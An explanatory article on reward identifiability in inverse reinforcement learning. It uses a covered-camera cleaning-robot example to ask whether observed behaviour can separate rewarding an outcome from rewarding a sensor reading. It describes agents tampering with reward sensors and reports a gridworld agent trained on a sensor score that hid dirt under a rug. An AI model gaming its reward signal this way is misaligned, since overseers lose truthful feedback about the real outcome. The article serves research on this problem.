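# Reward identifiability and the ambiguity between outcomes and sensor readings

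## What is the ambiguity between outcomes and sensor readings, and when is an ambiguity harmless?

Reward identifiability is a topic in machine learning theory that concerns how much an observer can infer about an agent's reward function, which represents its goal, from the agent's behaviour or people's judgements of that behaviour. Usually, many reward functions fit the same evidence equally well, and more evidence of the same kind does not narrow them down. Some of the differences between these functions have no practical consequence. It is less clear whether this is true of the difference between rewarding an outcome, such as a clean floor, and rewarding a sensor's reading of that outcome, such as a camera picture with no dirt in it. While the camera works and nobody interferes with it, behaviour that earns one reward also earns the other.

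### Agents, rewards and values

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, call the program the agent and everything outside it the environment. After each action, the environment gives the agent a new situation and a number, the reward, which the agent tries to maximize over time. This framework doesn't specify what the number represents in the world.

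The usual mathematical form of the picture is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states the environment can be in and a set of actions the agent can take. The dynamics, or transition function, τ(s′ | s, a), give the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each such transition. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so a reward of 1 arriving t steps from now counts as γ^t.

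A policy is a rule that says, for each state, which action the agent takes or with what probability it takes each one. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted reward that the agent can expect to collect from that state onwards. An optimal policy has the highest possible value from every state, and those highest values satisfy the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of Σ τ(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], where the sum is over all next states s′.

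The value of a state is thus the immediate reward plus the average discounted value of the next state, when the agent takes the best available action. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that this equation has exactly one solution when the discount is below 1. The dynamics, reward and discount together therefore determine the values.

Many authors use a simpler reward that depends only on the state and the action. Averaging R(s, a, s′) over the next states always produces such a reward and leaves every value unchanged. But Skalse and Abate (2024) note in passing, in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that the averaged reward matches the original only under the dynamics used to compute the averages. Anyone who plans to change the dynamics later has to keep the next state in the reward.

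### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it, whereas reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for a policy. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) set out the problem for agents that behave optimally. They proposed using IRL for apprenticeship, in which a machine learns a task from an expert, and for finding out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising.

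Learning rewards from demonstrations is useful because good rewards are hard to write by hand and demonstrations are often plentiful. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on the learned reward improved a measure of global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

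In Skalse and Abate's loose statement of the task, an observer sees a policy computed from an unknown reward function, relative to some dynamics and discount, and must find a reward function as similar as possible to the unknown one, "in some relevant sense". The observer also needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how rewards turn into behaviour. The simplest is that the agent acts optimally.

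Even with the right behavioural model, the inferred reward is rarely unique. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) traces the difficulty back to Ng and Russell and gives its most extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere. Every action then earns the same reward, so every policy is optimal, including the one observed. An observer who could see all the policies the agent regards as equally good could recognise the zero reward, because every possible policy would be among them. The amount of ambiguity therefore depends on what the data contain.

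### Outcomes and the readings that stand for them

An outcome reward depends on the state of the world that the designer cares about. A sensor reward depends on what a measuring device reports about that state. The difference between them is an old worry in AI safety. Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an entry in an online reference work on the subject, describes a designer who presses a reward button when an apricot appears on a plate. The designer intends the agent to have only one effective way to earn the reward, which is to put a real apricot on the plate. A sufficiently capable agent would have other ways to produce the same reward input.

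Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, analyse an idealised agent that learns its goal from what it observes, and find that it can never separate the reward signal from what the signal refers to. If people send the agent a large reward because something in the world pleases them, it may conclude that sending the reward was itself what pleased them, and "no observation can refute that".

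*The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article for a general audience in The Conversation, gives a simpler version of the ambiguity. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, and a camera shows the number to the agent as its reward. Every past reward has matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. The agent could find out which match matters by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. It would then receive the number on the paper as its reward. This test can distinguish the two explanations, but it can only provide evidence against the box's number being the reward, because the reward in this set-up comes through the camera.

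In that story, the agent itself is unsure which reward it has, whereas in IRL an outside observer is unsure which of the two rewards the agent is pursuing. Both are unsure because their data come only from situations in which the sensor reading and the outcome agree.

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a five-by-five grid with four dirty cells and a disposal bin. A simulated robot can vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin, or it can throw a rug over the dirt. The sensor score counts the cells that do not look dirty, while the true score counts only deliveries to the bin. Osei first ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The policy that always covered dirt averaged 24.0 on the sensor score with no deliveries, and the one that always cleaned averaged 23.9 with 3.6 deliveries, so the sensor score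 alone gives no reason to prefer cleaning. Osei then trained a neural network on the sensor score, with some extra guidance towards the dirt, and it settled on a policy that covered two of the dirty cells and delivered nothing.

That result concerns an agent that already has the sensor reward. Osei proves an exact identity for the grid that bears on identifiability. Over any episode, the rise in the sensor score equals the number of deliveries, plus the number of times the robot covers dirt, plus one if the robot still holds a piece of dirt when time runs out. If the robot never covers dirt and holds none at the end, the rise in the sensor score therefore equals the true score. An observer who saw only such episodes, together with both scores, could not tell which score the robot was working for.

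### When an ambiguity is benign

An observer who cannot identify the true reward may still know enough for the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) makes this precise by treating both the data used to learn a reward and the uses of the learned reward as things one can compute from a reward function.

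Let f be the function that maps each reward to the data it would produce, such as the optimal policies in a certain environment. If the true reward is R*, the observer sees f(R*). With unlimited data, a sensible learning method finds some reward R′ with f(R′) = f(R*), but the data give no reason to prefer one such reward over another. So f sorts all reward functions into groups, where two rewards are in the same group exactly when they produce the same data. The group containing R* is the observer's remaining ambiguity, and the reward is partially identifiable when that group has more than one member.

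Now let g be the function that turns a reward into whatever the observer wants from it, such as a policy for a new robot. This also sorts the rewards into groups, and here two rewards share a group when they give the same result in use. Learning the wrong member of such a group costs nothing. An ambiguity is benign for a use when, for every pair of rewards R₁ and R₂,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

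If any two rewards that produce the same data also give the same result in a given use, Skalse and colleagues say that the use tolerates the ambiguity of the data source.

Whether an ambiguity is harmless therefore depends on what the reward is for. Suppose the data are the optimal policies of a cleaning robot. Doubling every reward leaves those policies unchanged, so the data cannot distinguish a reward from its double. This doesn't matter to someone who wants to build a second robot that behaves optimally in the same building, but it does matter to someone who wants to weigh the value of the robot's work against its electricity bill, because doubling the reward doubles that value. Skalse and Abate similarly distinguish two reasons for doing IRL. A reward inferred for imitation need not match the demonstrator's real intentions as long as it helps with the imitation, but a reward inferred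 to understand what the demonstrator wants has to match them as closely as possible.

The statement should also specify the environment, because a policy is optimal only under particular dynamics. Computing a policy for one building is a different function g from computing a policy for another. Skalse and colleagues chart which uses tolerate which data sources, but warn that they assume a fixed environment and that uses in other environments may tolerate less ambiguity.

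Much of the appeal of inferring a reward is that it can be used in other environments. Arora and Doshi repeat Stuart Russell's argument that a reward function is inherently more transferable than a policy. They write that a slight change in the dynamics can make a learned policy useless, while the learned reward still applies. Economists who infer preferences from choices rely on the same idea. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which researchers estimated what Danish households want from cars under the country's very high tax on new ones, then predicted what those households would do at tax rates Denmark had hardly tried. For the behavioural models in common use, however, Skalse and Abate find that the ambiguity is harmless if the learned reward is used only in the environment where it was learned, but they find no guarantee of robust transfer to a new one. These positions are compatible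 if we read Russell's argument as a claim about the true reward, because an observer who has picked one reward out of a large group may not have the true one.

The definitions describe the minimum ambiguity, which is what remains unknown even with unlimited data and a correct behavioural model. Real observers have neither, so they may face more. The definitions also imply that anything computed from an object is at least as ambiguous about the reward as the object is. For example, if a robot's policy depends only on its estimates of how good each action is, then two rewards that produce the same estimates also produce the same policy.

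### The covered-camera example

The smallest example of the whole problem has one robot, one room and three states. In D the floor is dirty, in C it is clean, and in K it is dirty but the camera is covered, so its picture shows no dirt. The robot starts in D and has two actions, "clean" and "cover". Once the room is in C or K, it stays there whatever the robot does. The discount factor is 0.9. The robot receives a reward each time it enters a state, and staying in a state for another step counts as entering it again.

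The outcome reward is 1 for arriving in C and 0 otherwise. The sensor reward is 1 for arriving in C or K, because the camera shows a spotless floor in both.

Under the training dynamics, "clean" moves the room from D to C with probability 0.4 and otherwise leaves it in D. The camera is out of reach, so "cover" does nothing and the room stays in D.

Start with the outcome reward. A robot in C collects 1 at every step for ever, which is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. An attempt at cleaning from D succeeds with probability 0.4, and success is worth 1 on arrival plus 0.9 × 10 afterwards, again 10 in all. With probability 0.6 the attempt fails and the robot is back in D one step later, where its prospects are worth 0.9 times what they were. If V is the value of D for a robot that keeps cleaning, then

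V = 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0.9 × V = 4 + 0.54V,

so V = 4/0.46, or about 8.70. Trying "cover" once and cleaning from then on only wastes a step, and is worth 0.9 × 8.70, or about 7.83. The optimal policy is to clean.

These steps are the same under the sensor reward, because it differs from the outcome reward only on arrival in K, and no action leads from D or C to K under the training dynamics.

| Value in training | Outcome reward | Sensor reward |
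|---|---|---|
| D, choosing "clean" | 8.70 | 8.70 |
| D, choosing "cover" once, then cleaning | 7.83 | 7.83 |
| C | 10 | 10 |
| K | 0 | 10 |

The two rewards agree on more than the best policy. A robot that picks "clean" with probability p each time it is in D, and "cover" otherwise, earns 4p/(0.1 + 0.36p) under either reward. Cleaning half the time, for example, earns about 7.14 whether the reward counts clean floors or clean pictures. Every possible run from D yields the same rewards at the same times, so the two rewards rank all policies identically. The ambiguity between them is therefore benign for choosing this robot's policy when it starts in D under the training dynamics.

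The bottom row of the table shows that this verdict depends on how the reward is used. If the two rewards were used to judge how bad it would be for the room to be in K, they would give 0 and 10, and the ambiguity would not be harmless even under the training dynamics. Skalse and Abate assume for convenience that the agent can reach every state, and remark that one can delete any state it cannot reach. Deleting K makes the outcome reward and the sensor reward the same function, which removes the ambiguity. Keeping K in the model makes sense only if one thinks the room might someday reach it.

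Potential shaping alters a reward without changing the optimal policies under any dynamics. It gives each state an arbitrary fixed score, then adds to the reward for each move the discounted score of the state the agent enters minus the score of the state it leaves. An observer who confuses a reward with a shaped version of it can therefore use the result in any building and still get the right behaviour. The outcome reward and the sensor reward also lead to the same behaviour in a room where the camera is out of reach. The open question is whether they agree for the same kind of reason or only because of where the camera hangs.

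## Which changes to a reward are harmless in every environment?

Programs learn slowly when the only reward comes at the end of a long task, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way. They call this reward shaping, after a method of animal training. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, gives the example of teaching a dog to fetch slippers. The trainer first rewards it for going into the closet, then for approaching the slippers, then for picking them up. A program can learn to collect the extra rewards instead of completing the task. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

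Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential shaping can never cause this kind of trouble. If Φ(s) is the score, or potential, of state s, the term it adds to the reward for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If the potential rises towards the goal, riding towards it earns a bonus, but riding back loses about as much, and a full circle earns nothing overall. The theorem is that adding such a term to any reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever the dynamics. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number is also harmless, as is adding the same constant to every reward, which is shaping with the same potential in every state. *Reward Shaping*, a set of lecture notes updated in 2025, traces a similar result back to Porteus in 1975.

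### Why potential shaping is harmless

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, prove the theorem with a telescoping sum, in which each term cancels part of the one before. Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. After discounting, the shaping term adds

- γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) at the first step,
- γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) at the second,
- γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) at the third.

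The positive part of each line cancels the negative part of the next, so after T steps only γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. Discounting shrinks the first term towards zero as T grows, so over an endless run the shaping terms add up to −Φ(s₀). The agent can't influence this amount, because it depends only on where the run started.

The dynamics played no part in the argument. The cancellation happens in every single run, so it survives any averaging over runs, whatever their probabilities. For every policy π, therefore, the value under the shaped reward is

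V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s).

Klassen points out that this holds for bad policies as well as good ones, so a policy that was nearly optimal before shaping falls short of the optimum by the same margin afterwards.

A shaped reward can look like a reward for a different goal. In the covered-camera example, if we shape the outcome reward using each state's value under the training dynamics as its potential, the potentials are 8.70 for D, 10 for C and 0 for K. The reward for moving from D to C becomes 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 8.70 = 1.30. The reward for staying in D becomes 0.9 × 8.70 − 8.70 = −0.87, and the reward for staying in C becomes 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0. The robot now loses 0.87 for every step in which the floor stays dirty, gains 1.30 once when the floor becomes clean, and gets nothing for a clean floor after that. Starting from D, the value of always cleaning falls from 8.70 to 0, and the value of covering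 once and then cleaning falls from 7.83 to −0.87. Both fall by 8.70, so the gap between them is unchanged.

This potential makes the best attainable value zero in every state, which leaves the program little to learn. Designers usually can't use it exactly, because they would have to know the values in advance, but they can approximate it. Parr reports an observation by Wiewiora that a designer gets the same effect by leaving the reward alone and starting the program's value estimates at the potential. Shaping of this kind works like a hint about how to reach the goal, and a bad hint can slow learning without changing which policies are best.

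An observer can't tell a reward from its shaped versions by watching optimal behaviour, even in every possible environment. This ambiguity is harmless for choosing a policy, but not for judging how good a state is, since the value of D in the example went from 8.70 to 0.

The proof needs the leftover term γ^T Φ(s_T) to vanish. It always does with finitely many states, but Jenner and colleagues warn that with infinitely many, the potentials may grow along a run as fast as discounting shrinks them. In a task that stops after a fixed number of steps, the leftover term remains and gives the agent a reason to finish in a state with a high potential. *Reward Shaping* removes this incentive by subtracting the final state's potential from the final reward. According to the notes, if the reward depends only on the state and the action, the shaping term has to use the average potential of the next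 state, which depends on the environment's dynamics.

### The converse

Ng and colleagues also proved that for every added term F that isn't potential-based, there are some dynamics and some original reward for which adding F changes the optimal policies. A term F isn't potential-based if no potential function Φ gives F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) on every transition. Such a term may still do no damage in most environments, or with the particular reward someone has in mind.

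Jenner and colleagues argue in the opposite direction, from the assumption that F never changes the optimal policies to the conclusion that it must be a shaping term. If F is harmless with every original reward, it is harmless when that reward is zero everywhere. Every policy is optimal under a zero reward, so every policy must also be optimal when F is the entire reward. This must be true in every environment, so one can pick environments that would reveal whether F rewards some policies more than others.

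Suppose first that F paid more for getting from s to s′ by one action than by another. In an environment where both actions always lead from s to s′, a policy that used the worse-paid action would not be optimal. F therefore can't depend on the action. Next, take two endless runs that begin in the same state, and pick dynamics under which the agent can follow either of them with certainty. All policies are equally good, so both runs must earn the same total. Call this total G(s). A run that starts by moving from s to s′ earns F for that step and γG(s′) for the rest, so

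G(s) = F(s, a, s′) + γG(s′).

Now let Φ(s) = −G(s). Rearranging gives F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is the shaping formula.

The original version of the converse assumes that the designer knows nothing about the dynamics, so any action might lead from any state to any other. Real designers know more. For example, they know that a robot on a grid can't jump from one corner to the opposite one, even if they don't know where the walls are or how slippery the floor is. Jenner and colleagues therefore fix a list of possible transitions and ask which terms are harmless in every environment that allows only those transitions. Shaping terms are still the only harmless ones, provided that whenever a state can lead to two different next states, a different action could lead to each. A term then needs to fit the shaping formula only on the listed transitions, which matters for the camera.

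### Checking a term by its loops

Summing a term around loops is a quick way to test whether it is potential shaping. Without discounting, a potential-shaping term adds up to the potential of the last state on a path minus the potential of the first. On a loop these are the same state, so the sum must be zero.

Klassen shows this with a simplified bicycle example. Each step has a reward of −1, and a designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. One step forward and one step back then give 2 − 1 = 1 together, so the rider can accumulate reward forever without reaching the goal. If the designer instead gives successive positions the potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, the step forward still gives 2 but the step back gives −4. The loop then totals −2, the same as without the bonus.

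With discounting, the term doesn't have to add up to zero around a loop, because the potential at the end counts for less than the same potential at the start. A loop of n steps from s back to s adds −(1 − γⁿ)Φ(s). Any loop through s therefore determines Φ(s), and all loops through s have to give the same value. In the shortest loop, the agent stays in s for one step. If the term adds f for that step, then f = γΦ(s) − Φ(s), so Φ(s) = −f/(1 − γ).

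Jenner and colleagues compare shaping to moving through a conservative force field, such as gravity, where the energy needed doesn't depend on the route between two points. A shaping term likewise adds the same amount along any two paths with the same start, end and number of steps. One can test a term on pairs of two-step paths that share a start and an end, which the paper calls diamonds. If the term adds different amounts along the two paths of any diamond, it isn't shaping. Passing this test on every diamond proves that the term is shaping, provided that any two moves out of a state can come together again one step later.

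### The sensor reward is not a shaped outcome reward

In the covered-camera example, the sensor reward minus the outcome reward is 1 on arrival in K and 0 on every other move. If this difference is potential shaping, the moves where the robot stays in the same state determine the potentials. Staying in D or C adds 0, so both states have potential 0. Staying in K adds 1, so the potential of K is −1/0.1 = −10. These potentials determine what the shaping term must add on every other move.

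| Move | Sensor reward minus outcome reward | Shaping with Φ(D) = 0, Φ(C) = 0, Φ(K) = −10 |
|---|---|---|
| D to D | 0 | 0 |
| D to C | 0 | 0 |
| C to C | 0 | 0 |
| K to K | 1 | 1 |
| D to K | 1 | −9 |

The last row doesn't match. A shaping term that added 1 for every step with the camera covered would have to subtract 9 when the robot covered the camera, to cancel the later additions, which are worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 at that moment. The sensor reward subtracts nothing at that step and adds 1 instead. A diamond also shows the mismatch. The robot can get from D to K in two steps by waiting and then covering the camera, or by covering it and then waiting. The difference between the rewards adds 0.9 along the first path and 1.9 along the second.

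Rescaling the outcome reward doesn't remove the contradiction. Suppose the sensor reward were a shaped version of c times the outcome reward, for some positive number c. The outcome reward is 0 on every move into D or K, so multiplying it by c changes nothing there. Staying in D still requires the potential at D to be 0, and staying in K still requires the potential at K to be −10. Shaping would therefore add −9 on the move from D to K, but the actual difference between the rewards on that move is 1.

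Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all lotteries over runs alike if and only if one is a shaped and positively rescaled version of the other. A lottery here is any set of probabilities for the different runs that start in a given state. The outcome and sensor rewards are not related in this way, so they disagree about some lottery. For example, the outcome reward gives 0 both to staying in D for ever and to covering the camera straight away, whereas the sensor reward gives 0 to the first and 10 to the second.

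However, the difference between the two rewards departs from the shaping formula in only one row of the table, the move from D to K, and no action makes that move in training, while the camera is out of reach. Jenner and colleagues describe this situation, in which the designer knows that certain transitions are impossible. As long as nothing leads into K or out of it, the sensor reward is the outcome reward plus a shaping term with potential −10 in K. The formula V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s) then explains why, in training, K has value 0 under the outcome reward and 10 under the sensor reward, while D and C each have the same value under both.

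In the training room, the sensor and outcome rewards agree for the same reason that a reward agrees with its shaped versions, but their agreement survives fewer changes to the room. An ordinary shaping term fits the formula on every move, including moves that nobody thought possible, whereas the difference between the sensor and outcome rewards stops fitting as soon as any move connects K to the rest of the room. That move could be uncovering the camera as well as covering it. For the move from K to D, shaping would have to add 10, but the actual difference is 0.

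### When the discount changes

Potential shaping is harmless under all dynamics, but only for one discount factor, because γ appears in the shaping term itself. Suppose a designer computes the term with discount γ₁ and an agent then uses it with a different discount γ₂. The neighbouring parts no longer cancel completely. Over an endless run the term now adds

−Φ(s₀) + (γ₁ − γ₂) · [Φ(s₁) + γ₂Φ(s₂) + γ₂²Φ(s₃) + …].

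The first part is harmless, as before. The second has the same effect as an extra reward of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′) each time the agent enters a state s′. Since the potentials can be any numbers, this extra reward can favour any state, and it can be large even when the two discounts are close.

Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with three states. From s₀ the agent can go to s₂ directly or through s₁. Whatever the original reward, adding γ₁X to the move from s₀ to s₁ and subtracting X from the move from s₁ to s₂ is potential shaping, with potential X in s₁ and 0 elsewhere. For an agent with discount γ₁, the two changes cancel after discounting. For an agent with discount γ₂, they change the value of the detour by (γ₁ − γ₂)X. If γ₁ = 0.9, γ₂ = 0.89 and X = 1,000, the second agent gains 900 and loses 890, so it now prefers the detour if the direct route was better by less than 10.

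Skalse and Abate's general theorems cover any data source that can't distinguish a reward from its shaped versions under one discount, including the behaviour of optimal agents. Such data can't guarantee a reward with the right optimal policies under any other discount, unless the agent's actions never affect what happens next. They also measure how differently the remaining candidate rewards can rank policies, on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference can reach 1, whatever the true reward is and however small the change in the discount.

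The cleaning robot has the same difficulty even without the camera. If C has a potential of −20 and the other states have a potential of 0, the shaped outcome reward is 1 − 18 = −17 for moving from D to C and 1 − 18 + 20 = 3 for each further step in C. With the original discount of 0.9, a successful attempt at cleaning is worth −17 + 0.9 × 30 = 10, the same as under the unshaped reward. If a designer puts this shaped reward into a robot with a discount of 0.8, a constant reward of 3 is worth only 15, so success is worth −17 + 0.8 × 15 = −5. The robot does better by leaving the floor dirty, which earns 0. Under the unshaped outcome reward, the same robot would get 5 from a successful attempt and would go on cleaning.

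This matters when the demonstrator and the machine that will use the reward discount differently, as is likely when the demonstrator is a person. Skalse and Abate cite a large body of behavioural research suggesting that people don't discount by a constant factor per step, although most work on IRL assumes that they do. When the discounts differ, an observer can recover the demonstrator's reward correctly, up to shaping with the demonstrator's own discount, and still end up with a machine that behaves badly.

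### Rewards that fail the test and still agree

Two rewards can lead to the same behaviour in every environment even if their difference isn't shaping. The converse theorem doesn't rule this out, because it lets one choose the original reward as well as the dynamics. An observer who is unsure between two particular rewards has a narrower question, which is whether those two ever lead to different behaviour.

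Skalse and Abate describe such a pair. The first reward gives the agent 1 when it takes a certain action a in state s₁ and stays there, and 0.5 when the same action takes it to s₂. The second reward swaps the two numbers, and both rewards are 0 for everything else. No combination of shaping and rescaling turns one into the other, but they rank all policies the same way under all dynamics. This is because each gives the agent some average reward for taking a in s₁. The dynamics determine the size of that average, but it is positive under both rewards whenever a can lead to s₁ or s₂, and zero under both otherwise. The ranking therefore depends only on how often and how early a policy takes a in s₁.

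This doesn't conflict with their result about lotteries, because many lotteries over runs can't be produced by any policy under any dynamics. It is also consistent with the known result for a single environment. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) shows that two rewards rank all policies in an environment the same way exactly when they differ by shaping, positive rescaling and S′-redistribution, which moves reward between an action's possible next states while keeping its average fixed. For the pair with the swapped numbers, some combination of these changes turns one reward into the other under each dynamics, but the rescaling factor depends on the dynamics.

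The outcome and sensor rewards are not a pair of this kind. In a room where "clean" never works and "cover" always does, every policy starting from D earns 0 under the outcome reward. Under the sensor reward, covering the camera at once earns 10 and never covering it earns 0. The two rewards therefore rank the policies differently, but covering the camera in this room doesn't lower the outcome reward, because the floor would have stayed dirty anyway. Covering lowers the outcome reward only where the robot could have cleaned the floor instead.

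## What can behaviour in a single environment reveal about the reward?

An observer usually has a record of an agent's behaviour in only one environment, with one set of dynamics. Potential shaping changes the reward without changing the agent's behaviour in any environment, so no record of behaviour can rule out shaped versions of the true reward. A record from one environment is usually consistent with many other rewards as well. It rules out fewer of them if it shows only the agent's best actions than if it shows how often the agent takes each action. People's judgements of whole runs are consistent with a different set of rewards.

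### Watching an agent that always acts optimally

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell characterised all the rewards that make a given policy optimal. Assume that the reward depends only on the state and that the observer knows the dynamics and an optimal policy. Label the actions so that the policy picks a₁ in every state. Let R be the list of rewards, one per state, and let P_a be the matrix of probabilities with which action a leads from each state to each other state. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introductory article, reports their result that the policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

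(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 in every state,

where I is the identity matrix.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides from Seoul National University, derives this condition from the Bellman equation. The reward depends only on the current state, so actions differ only in which states they lead to. The state values under the observed policy satisfy V = R + γP_a₁V, so V = (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R. The condition therefore requires that the next state after a₁ be worth at least as much, on average, as the next state after a.

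In the covered-camera example, both actions have the same effect in C, and also in K, so the condition excludes nothing there. In D, cleaning gives the robot a 0.4 chance of moving to C, while trying to cover the camera leaves it in D, so the condition reduces to R(C) ≥ R(D). An observer who knows the robot's optimal policy perfectly can conclude that a clean floor has at least as high a reward as a dirty one, but nothing about the reward for K, which could be any number.

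A reward of zero everywhere also fits the observed behaviour, so Ng and Russell added a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe it as picking the reward that separates the optimal policy most sharply from the others. In the camera example, the rule can't distinguish the outcome reward from the sensor reward, because cleaning beats covering by (0.4/0.46) × [R(C) − R(D)], which doesn't involve K and is 0.87 for both.

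The set of candidate rewards grows if the reward may also depend on the action. For example, one candidate gives the agent 1 whenever it takes the action the observer saw it take, and 0 otherwise. The observed policy receives the maximum reward at every step, so it is optimal under any dynamics. For the cleaning robot, this candidate rewards the motions of cleaning, regardless of what happens to the dirt.

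### Watching how often the agent takes each action

Optimal behaviour shows which action is best but not by how much. An agent that sometimes takes worse actions can reveal more, if it takes much worse actions less often than slightly worse ones. A soft-optimal policy does this by maximising the reward plus λ times the entropy of the agent's choices, −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s), which is largest when the agent picks all actions equally often. A large λ evens out the choices, while a λ close to 0 makes the agent take its best action almost every time.

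Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and following the soft-optimal policy afterwards, and let V(s) be the value of the state, with the entropy bonuses included in both. The policy then satisfies

λ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

An observer who knows λ can therefore work out the differences in value between actions from their frequencies. With λ = 1 and the outcome reward, the cleaning robot in D cleans about 77 per cent of the time and tries to cover the camera the other 23 per cent. The logarithm of the ratio is 1.21, so cleaning is worth 1.21 more than trying to cover the camera. In C and K the robot takes each action half the time, because its choice has no consequences there.

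Cao and colleagues proved how much this leaves open. Take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Exactly one reward on states and actions makes π soft-optimal and v its value function, namely

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ τ(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

The policy fixes only the first term. An observer can choose v freely, and each choice gives a different reward that explains the behaviour perfectly.

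Half of the theorem is a rearrangement. Since Q(s, a) is f(s, a) plus the average discounted value of the next state, substituting it into the equation for the policy gives the formula. The other half starts from an arbitrary v and has to show that an agent with reward f really has the value function v. Let g(s) be the difference between the agent's actual value and v(s), divided by λ. The Bellman equation for soft-optimal agents then becomes

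exp g(s) = Σ π(a | s) exp(γ Σ τ(s′ | s, a) g(s′)), where the outer sum is over actions.

In the state where g is smallest, the right-hand side is an average of terms that are all at least exp(γ × the smallest g), so the smallest g is at least γ times itself. Because γ is below 1, this is impossible for a negative number, so g can't be negative. The same argument in the state where g is largest shows that g can't be positive. So g is zero everywhere, and the agent's value function is v.

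Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so n numbers remain free. The cleaning robot's reward has six numbers and its policy supplies three. The other three are the values of D, C and K.

For this robot, the values 14.69 for D, 16.93 for C and 6.93 for K give the outcome reward, averaged over next states. Raising the value of K to 16.93 and keeping the other two the same gives the sensor reward, with the same policy and formula. In K the formula reduces to 0.1 × v(K) − 0.69, which is 0 for the lower value and 1 for the higher one. The choice between the two rewards therefore depends only on the value of K, one of the three numbers that behaviour does not determine.

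Any two rewards that fit the same policy differ by a shaping term in which the potential of the next state is averaged over the environment's dynamics. Cao and colleagues attribute this ambiguity to Q, which combines the immediate reward with the value of future states. They also show that observing agents with the same reward in two sufficiently different environments can separate the two.

Setting v to zero everywhere gives the reward λ log π(a | s), which is −0.26 for cleaning and −1.47 for covering in D, and −0.69 for any action in the other states. An agent with this reward considers only the present step and is rewarded directly for behaving as it does. Cao and colleagues point out that many methods based on maximum entropy tacitly assume such a short-sighted demonstrator. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that, for tasks with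 a fixed number of steps, a standard form of IRL restricted to such rewards is equivalent to fitting a policy directly to the demonstrations, so the reward is another way of writing down the policy.

The ambiguity remains even if agents don't like randomness. Economists often assume that people always choose the best option, but that each option's payoff includes a random part that only the chooser sees. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) proves that if these random parts follow a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly those of a soft-optimal agent, so nobody can tell the two explanations apart from a record of states and actions. Kang credits the classical identification result for the economists' version to Magnac and Thesmar (2002).

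### Larger state spaces and limited data

Cao and colleagues worked with finitely many states and actions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extended the identifiability results to very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones such as the possible positions of a robot or images from a real camera.

They also study how quickly a learned reward improves with more demonstrations. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n demonstrations. But their measure counts errors in each direction in the space of weights according to how much the data can reveal about that direction. Suppose the cleaning robot's reward has one weight for clean floors and another for covered cameras. No policy covers the camera in training, so the data don't depend on the second weight and the measure ignores errors in it. More demonstrations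 improve the estimate of the first weight but don't reduce the uncertainty about the second.

The infinite-data theorems assume that the observer knows the policy in every state. Cao and colleagues note that an observer could learn it by counting actions over a long run if every state can lead to every other. The cleaning room doesn't meet this condition, because the robot never leaves C and never gets to K. The observer needs many runs from D to learn the policy there, and even unlimited runs from D wouldn't show what the robot would do in K.

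### Noisy cameras and unreachable cameras

Cao and colleagues leave the next state out of the reward, since averaging over it changes no value in a fixed environment. Skalse and colleagues keep it in and find a further ambiguity. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ differ by S′-redistribution when they have the same average for every state and action:

Σ τ(s′ | s, a) R₁(s, a, s′) = Σ τ(s′ | s, a) R₂(s, a, s′).

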